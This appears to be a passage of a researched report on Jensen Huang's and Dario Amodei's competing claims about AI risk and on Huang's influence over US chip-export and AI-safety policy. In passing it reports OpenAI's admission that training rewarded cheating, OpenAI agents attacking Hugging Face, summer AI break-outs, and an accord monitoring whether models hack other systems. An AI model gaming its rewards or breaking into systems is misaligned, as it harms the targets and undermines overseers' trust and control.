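Huang said in Paris that Amodei wanted only Anthropic to build AI and thought it was so expensive that "nobody else should do it", according to Fortune (2025). A few weeks later, the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz put a stronger version of the claim to Amodei, that he wanted to control the whole industry. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei replied, in the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025).

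Amodei said Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a safety practice and others feel they should copy it. His main example was the responsible scaling policy, a lab's published plan for adding safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, and he said this helped people inside other companies argue for their own. That is a good answer to the claim that he wants only Anthropic to build AI, since a company with that aim would have no reason to help its rivals improve.

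In the same interview, Amodei complained that critics were "imputing all these bizarre motives" to him. Minutes later he did the same to people who opposed regulating AI, saying they had "dollar signs in all of their eyes". He also called them "far more financially invested" in AI than he was, which was true.

Huang is still richer than any of Anthropic's founders, even though the company's value rose from about $60 billion when he spoke to the $965 billion given in the title of Bloomberg's June 2026 programme *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting $200 billion almost evenly, or about $29 billion each. Huang owned about 3.61% of Nvidia when he resigned, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Nvidia was worth $3.7 trillion a few days later,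 which made his stake worth about $134 billion, more than four times as much as each co-founder's share. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Amodei answered the charge of "doom marketing" in the Bloomberg programme. According to The News International, he said that he discussed ways to deal with the risks in every interview, and that three-second clips on social media made his warnings look like a stunt. This shows that he does more than frighten people, but his warnings could still be good for business. Elsewhere in the programme he said that some of the first companies to try an Anthropic model had told him, "this is a super weapon, please don't release this". A bank that hears this learns that the model is extremely good as well as dangerous.

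In 2025 Dario Amodei told Kantrowitz that he would call for the industry "to slow down a lot" if models got a few years ahead and safety techniques did not improve. Fourteen months later he proposed a slowdown. This is the best evidence that he means what he says, but by then Anthropic was one of the leading companies, which have the least to lose when everyone slows down.

### What a slowdown would cost Nvidia

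Gizmodo argued that if the doomers have a hidden agenda, as Huang claims, it is hard not to see one in him too, namely "padding his bottom line". Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book", an investor's phrase for promoting what you own, but was also a genuine techno-optimist.

If customers cut their data-centre orders by 10% from the latest quarter's level, Nvidia would lose about $10.8 billion in revenue a quarter, or $43 billion a year. Nvidia's products cost it about 25% of what it charges for them, according to its results, so roughly $32 billion of that would be lost profit before tax and other expenses.

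A slowdown at the frontier labs might not cut Nvidia's orders much. Huang says the labs account for 25 to 30% of demand, so they would have to cut their own orders by 33 to 40% to reduce the total by 10%. Safety testing also uses chips. A lab that spends 80 units of compute on making its models more capable and 20 on checking them could cut capability work to 60 units, double the checking to 40, and still need 100 units. Huang expects the labs' spending on checking to grow.

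Investors seem less relaxed. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the first trading day after Amodei proposed slowing down, and a fall of that size at November's share price would cost Huang about $4.5 billion. Nvidia has also taken on obligations that make sense only if the AI industry keeps growing. The figures below for its shareholdings come from Dina (2026), *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*; those for its guarantees come from Osmonbekov (2026), *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*; and those for its commitments to suppliers come from secwatch.observer.

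| What Nvidia has at stake | Size | What a slump in AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sales | $107.6 billion a quarter | Reduce them |
| Shares in other companies, many of them customers | $99 billion in July | Lower their value |
| Guarantees of other companies' credit | $118 billion | Make Nvidia pay if they can't |
| Commitments to its own suppliers | $390 billion | Leave Nvidia with parts it can't sell |

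Nvidia's sales in the latest quarter cost it about $29 billion to supply. At that rate, the $390 billion in the last row would last more than three years, so Nvidia needs sales to keep rising quickly. One data-centre project in Ohio accounts for $105 billion of the guarantees. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed", because a slump would hurt both its sales and its investments.

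Huang has a strong reason to want AI to grow fast, but it's less clear that he has a reason to want it to grow unsafely. A disaster that turned the public against AI would hurt Nvidia more than a 10% cut in orders, and shareholders would gain nothing from one that killed everyone.

### Nvidia's stake in the labs

Nvidia also owns part of the companies whose motives Huang questions. According to Dina, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that the company put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs, including $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026. Nvidia has also announced an investment in Anthropic. If the labs' warnings were a scheme to win a protected market, Nvidia would profit as a shareholder.

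Nvidia's interest as a supplier is much larger, though. If favourable rules doubled the value of those stakes, Nvidia would make a one-time gain of $50 billion. A 10% cut in orders would cost it $32 billion in profit every year, wiping out that gain in about 19 months. Nvidia also does better with many customers than with two or three powerful ones. Huang's public position is the one that would make Nvidia the most money, which is a fair reason for suspicion.

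According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia has announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. If it owned the site, Nvidia would lose from strict limits on open models, but it would also bear the cost of another break-in like July's, so it would gain from both lighter rules and better safety.

Huang joked at the Goldman Sachs conference that these investments weren't circular, since Nvidia put in a little and "a lot of money comes back". Critics object to the deals precisely because the money comes back as orders for chips.

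### How much weight an interested person's word deserves

Knowing each side's interests doesn't show who is right. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in fridges and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, fought the idea, and in 1975 its chairman reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale". By 1986 DuPont supported international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. It had a financial interest both when it was wrong and when it was right. Scientists settled the question by measuring the ozone layer.

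The same applies to arguments about AI. If Huang says that a trained model can be tested like a chip, anyone can check this by examining how models and chips work, so it doesn't matter that he sells chips. But when he says that there is no chance of disaster and gives no reason, listeners have only his word, and it matters a great deal whether he would have said it even if it were false.

Suppose you think a new AI system is as likely to be safe as not. An independent expert and an executive who profits from selling it both tell you it is safe. With some invented but reasonable numbers:

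| Who says it is safe | Chance they would say so if it were safe | Chance they would say so if it were unsafe | Your new estimate that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Executive | 95% | 80% | 54% |

The executive's reassurance barely moves you from 50%, because you would probably have heard it either way. If the same executive says that the system is unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe rises to 80%, because by these numbers an executive says so 20% of the time when the system is unsafe and 5% of the time when it is safe. American courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude second-hand testimony, but they can admit a remark by someone who is unavailable to testify if it was so damaging to that person that nobody sensible would have made it unless it were true.

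So Huang's 0% deserves little weight. His statement that labs unable to contain their experiments should shut down deserves more, because those labs use his chips. The labs' warnings are harder to judge because they are only partly against the labs' interest. They may scare off some customers and invite regulation, but they also advertise the product. OpenAI's admission that its training had rewarded cheating is stronger evidence, since it made the company look careless. The finding by Anthropic's head of economics that AI had not noticeably raised unemployment is also stronger evidence, since it did not support Amodei's forecast.

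Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's documents for going public listed both Amodei's reputation and the end of humanity as risks. That is weak evidence that the company's warnings are sincere, because lawyers tell companies to list every conceivable risk so that investors can't sue later.

### Warning while racing

It is odd that the labs keep building AI if they believe their warnings, and some of the people who share their fears have made this complaint most forcefully. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei and Altman signed, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The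 organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signatories agreed about Anthropic's conduct but not about how dangerous AI is. They included Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for a pause in AI development; the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI will wipe out humanity; and some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

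Anyone can check whether Anthropic dropped its commitments, so that criticism doesn't depend on the motives of the center's director, Dan Hendrycks. Someone could question his motives too, because he has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, for a symbolic salary of one dollar.

The February decision weakens Amodei's story about a race to the top, because his main example was the policy that Anthropic relaxed. It doesn't show that he made up the danger. He told Kantrowitz in 2025 that one company slowing down would not stop its competitors or America's adversaries. A lab that believed this would keep building even if it were frightened, for the same reason that both labs raced in the earlier example, but a lab that only wanted to win would give the same explanation.

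In the Bloomberg programme, Amodei compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret, but a French team published anyway. He then helped persuade President Roosevelt to begin research on an atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first, and in 1945 he petitioned against dropping it on Japan without warning. His case shows that someone can sincerely fear a technology and still help create it. But Germany never came close to a bomb, and a lab that races because of its rivals may also be overestimating them.

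### People with less to gain

Huang's theory about motives works best for chief executives. It doesn't fit Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", as Axios reported. It also fits Hinton poorly, since he left Google before he began his public warnings. Academics do have interests, such as attention and research grants, and Yoshua Bengio runs a non-profit that raises money for AI safety. But most of the 2,778 researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey worked on making AI better, and stricter rules would do little for their careers. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was still 5%.

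Some people who don't sell chips also agree with Huang that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor are university researchers, and the superforecasters who put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% were not defending an industry. Even someone who ignored everything Huang and Amodei have said would have to weigh the arguments to choose between 0.38% and 5%.

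## How much have his views changed policy and the industry?

In September 2026, President Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, Hong reported. Huang had spent the summer dismissing the same fears, and the two men talk often, but this doesn't establish that Huang persuaded him.

Huang may have changed policy, but nobody has shown that he did. He clearly has access to Trump, and Trump clearly agrees with him about most of AI policy, but Trump might have made the same decisions anyway. The best evidence of Huang's influence concerns chip sales to China. The evidence on AI safety is much weaker, and in June 2026 the administration did things that Huang had reason to dislike.

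### From Mar-a-Lago to the White House lunch

In July 2025 Trump told an audience in Washington that he had once wanted to break up Nvidia, before he had heard of the company or of Huang (Nolan 2025, *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*). Huang told Boak that his friendship with Trump began that spring, when he was in Florida to collect an award and Trump invited him to dinner at Mar-a-Lago. By October, Huang was telling reporters that "100%" of Trump's calls came at 10:30 at night, Trump's time (Axios, *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference*).

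In 2026 Air Force One stopped in Alaska to pick up Huang on the way to Trump's state visit to China. In October Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science. The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported that experts think he has more influence with Trump than Meta's Mark Zuckerberg or Amazon's Jeff Bezos.

Trump and Huang displayed their friendship in public on 14 September, when Trump phoned Huang during his interview at the All-In Summit and Huang put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said. Huang replied that everybody would win in America's AI race. But their views differ somewhat. Trump thinks the danger from AI is a hoax, whereas Scribner reported that Huang also said people should take whistleblowers' warnings seriously and praised Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, for his "great courage".

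Two weeks later Trump had the heads of the main AI companies to lunch at the White House, with Huang on his right and Musk on his left (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang and others questioned Amodei there about his public warnings, and that Amodei answered that it was important to be honest. The Journal relied on people familiar with the exchange, and Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, noted that her outlet had not verified the account. If it is right, Huang questioned his chief opponent in person and didn't change his mind. Amodei told reporters that day that the technology had "very real risks".

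Trump also has influence over Huang. After Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, Trump said he deserved a second chance (Combs, 2026, *Trump says Jensen Huang deserves 'second chance'*). When Huang got his job back three days later, Trump told CNBC that he had "felt very strongly that he should come back" and that an investigation had found bad judgement but no wrongdoing (transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO*, 2026). Trump's account fits Nvidia's own explanation of the decision, though he likes to claim credit.

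Huang therefore has good reasons to agree with Trump in public, and he was careful about this long before November. On an earnings call in May 2025, he attacked, without mentioning Trump, a new ban on selling one of Nvidia's chips to China. Minutes later he praised Trump by name for cancelling a different restriction (Sternlicht, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*). When the two men say the same thing, it is hard to tell which one is following the other.

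### Selling chips abroad

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, and Nvidia attacked it at once. Trump's Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and Huang called this "really terrific".

The rule would probably have been dropped even if Huang had kept quiet. Trump had been cancelling Biden's AI policies since his first day in office, other technology companies had objected to the rule, and several friendly governments disliked the caps. The announcement that it would be dropped came during Trump's tour of the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted huge numbers of chips.

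The ban Huang attacked on the same call is a better test of his influence, because the Trump administration imposed it and then reversed it. It covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia said the ban would cost it $10.5 billion in revenue in the first half of the year. Huang met Trump several times while the administration was deciding what China could buy.

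| Huang's meeting with Trump in 2025 | What happened within a week |
|---|---|
| Early April, dinner at Mar-a-Lago | The government required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales |
| 10 July, White House | Nvidia said the government had promised it H20 licences |
| 6 August, White House | The government began issuing the licences, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| 3 December, White House | Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200, for 25% of the revenue |

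The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The four weeks after these meetings make up about a ninth of the period from April to December. If the decisions were unrelated to the meetings, the chance of all three favourable ones falling in those weeks would be about 1 in 700.

But the April ban also came within a week of a meeting, and Huang didn't ask for the ban. Chief executives visit the White House when a decision that affects them is close, and reporters pay more attention to the visits for the same reason. So the dates show that Huang was there when officials were deciding, but not that he changed the outcome.

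Trade with China is the main rival explanation. By July 2025, China had been restricting exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that H20 sales to China were part of the deal to resume magnet exports. Trump approved H200 sales a few weeks after he and Xi agreed to a trade truce. Huang's lobbying could still have mattered, because somebody had to convince officials that these chips were safe to sell to China. According to Nolan, the New York Times reported that Huang spent months on this, working with White House allies such as David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser.

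The strongest evidence that Huang influenced policy comes from Trump. In August 2025 Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China, that Huang had asked for 15%, and that they had settled on 15%. Trump made the decision, so his account is direct evidence, though he may have embellished it. It concerns the price of the export licences more than whether to grant them. Nvidia gained little from the deal because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

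Trump gave a similar account two months later on a matter unrelated to AI. He cancelled a plan to send federal forces into San Francisco and said that Huang, Benioff and others had phoned to ask him to give the city a chance. San Francisco's mayor had also spoken to him, but the episode shows that Trump will change his plans after a call from Huang and say so. That makes it more plausible that Huang's calls about chips had an effect.

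In December 2025 Nvidia also won its fight against the GAIN AI Act, which Congress left out of the annual defence bill. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, had supported the act, but the White House sided with Nvidia.

Huang has not got everything he wanted, even on chips. In October 2025 Axios listed export approvals among the rewards of his friendship with Trump, but noted that Nvidia couldn't sell its best chips to China. It still can't, and in November 2026 the administration tightened the controls further with its rule on rented compute, during the eleven days when Huang wasn't running Nvidia. His absence is unlikely to explain the rule, because officials had probably been writing it for months. He didn't stop them while he was in charge, and they have kept the rule since he came back.

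### State laws and the accord

Huang complained about 50 sets of state rules on the day he met Trump in December 2025. Eight days later, Trump signed an order against those laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protecting companies from a costly mix of state requirements.

The earlier dates suggest that the meeting did not cause the order. Reporters had published a draft of the order in November, about two weeks before the meeting. House Republicans had tried to block state AI laws in May, and the Senate had rejected the idea in July by 99 votes to 1. Huang joined a campaign that others had started, after its main decision was nearly made. The order also achieved less than he wanted. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge such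 laws in court, and the laws in California and New York survived.

The September 2026 lunch produced a result much closer to his wishes. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of checks:

1. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into other systems.
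2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Banks and other large companies manage their risks in much the same way. The accord includes the outside auditors Huang had endorsed a few days before. It creates no new legal duties, which he had opposed, and has no penalties or timetable.

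Yet Zuckerberg wrote the accord. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's five sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. These accounts are better evidence of Huang's influence than matching dates, because they come from people who were there and describe what he did. On this evidence, he was an important supporter of the accord, but it might well have happened without him.

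Trump needed little persuading. On the morning of the lunch, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. But the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, which goes further than Huang did at Dreamforce. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

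Huang had also wanted more dialogue with China, and in September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump was unenthusiastic, saying he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was ahead, according to Rugaber and colleagues. If Huang had pressed Trump for such talks, he had not convinced him of their value.

### What happened in June

The administration had moved the other way a few months earlier. On 2 June Trump signed an order, postponed from May, that asks developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) calls it "business-friendlier" because it asks for up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) says the order encourages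 this access but does not require it.

Huang may have been the one who persuaded the White House to cut the wait by two-thirds, but the frontier labs had a more direct reason to complain, because they would have had to hand over their models and delay their launches. It is also unclear whether he disliked the final order. Two weeks later he still favoured some regulation, and he told Boak that national security should always come first.

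Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut off public access to them. This was a much harsher step than asking for early access. The models came back on 1 July, but Huang deserves little credit, since Anthropic had far more reason to press for their return and he had only told Boak that officials should be specific about the risk. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

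Huang still sounded worried in July. He told Axios that policymakers should consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and said yes when asked whether he feared the administration would overcorrect. That he complained to a reporter suggests he did not control Trump's AI policy.

By late September Trump was closer to Huang's position again, at least in public. Huang may have helped to bring him back. The economy may have helped too, since spending on data centres had lifted growth and the stock market, and Trump boasted about both at the lunch. Trump also saw AI as a race with China that could have only one winner. Whatever he says about hoaxes, the Commerce Department could still use export controls against a model, as it did in June.

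### Have other companies followed him?

Zuckerberg is Huang's most important ally among people who build models. He has distanced Meta from the calls to slow down, but for his own reasons, and nothing suggests that he got his views from Huang. Musk's position is less clear. He supported a slowdown on 12 September and signed the accord on 29 September, but has since followed Trump and Huang in dropping the word "artificial".

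The clearest change that other executives have adopted is the new name for AI, "super intelligence". Trump announced on 22 September that official documents would use the term, and he signed an order requiring it a week later (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) says that Huang "appears to be leading the charge" among executives. He corrected himself after saying "AI" at the White House, and he now calls data centres "superintelligence factories". Musk said that his company SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*).

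"Superintelligence" is an odd choice for people who want to calm the public, because safety researchers use the word for the kind of AI they fear most. The companies probably adopted it more because of Trump than because of Huang. Some told Lawler they would use "SI" with the president and the federal government, and others didn't expect it to spread further. One person compared it to oil companies adopting Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico.

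On safety, the labs that disagreed with Huang in early September still disagreed with him at the end of the month. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch. The next day, Altman told CNBC that "pacing our progress" sometimes meant not training a model at all. This fits Huang's advice not to ship an unsafe product, but OpenAI had begun to hold models back weeks before he gave it, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch but, despite Huang's efforts to gather support, did not sign the accord.

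Investors already agree with Huang that AI will keep growing, or they wouldn't be putting so much money into it, but that doesn't mean he convinced them it is safe. An investor who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe in 2060 can still expect to make money from Nvidia's shares in 2027.

### Voters and the new Congress

Huang also wants to reassure the public, but most Americans were uneasy about AI well before he began trying. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

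Those polls came before the summer's break-outs and Coxon's resignation, so they are only a baseline. To find out whether Huang has reassured anyone, pollsters would have to repeat the questions now and ask people whether they had heard his arguments. The new name has not caught on. Lawler reported that in a YouGov poll in the week of the White House lunch, 53% preferred the term "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". He also wrote that polls suggest most Americans don't think AI is a hoax, which is why they worry about it.

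In November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that wanted more safety rules did well. The election is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of Huang's arguments, but better evidence that politicians can safely oppose them.

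WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda of the new Congress, which sits from January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. Warren, who is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, has attacked Huang's closeness to Trump for some time. In 2025 she complained that he had not testified to the Senate but had time for "a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago".

According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and Democrats will have far fewer Senate seats than that. To avoid a veto, they could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, as supporters of the GAIN AI Act tried to do.

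This makes Huang more dependent on Trump. Until now a friendly Congress could quietly drop the bills Huang disliked, but from January his main protection will be the president's veto. Spiering (2026), in *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang*, argues that Trump's economic vision increasingly rests on their relationship. This suggests that Trump won't readily end it, despite his recent hints.

### Evidence that would show cause

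To prove that Huang changed a decision, someone would have to know what officials intended before they heard from him. If a Commerce Department draft from late November 2025 barred Nvidia from selling the H200 to China, and another from after 3 December allowed the sales and cited his meeting with Trump, that would come close to proof. If the November draft already allowed the sales, Huang probably made no difference to the decision.

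Sworn testimony could be nearly as useful. Sacks and Lutnick know who argued for the H20 and the H200, and what they said. Someone at the White House knows why 90 days became 30. Nvidia's directors know which officials contacted them before they brought Huang back. House members have already questioned Huang privately, and a published transcript might show whether they asked about any of this. Starting in January, committees can demand such evidence, though the White House could resist by claiming executive privilege, a president's right to keep some advice confidential.

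Other sources are less promising. Companies have to report every three months how much they spend on lobbying, on which subjects and at which agencies, but not what anyone said. The law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so Huang's own calls don't have to appear in these reports. As of early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

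The public can first request a president's records five years after he leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034. He can keep confidential advice closed for another seven years. Even then, the log of a 10:30 p.m. call may list only who called and how long they talked.
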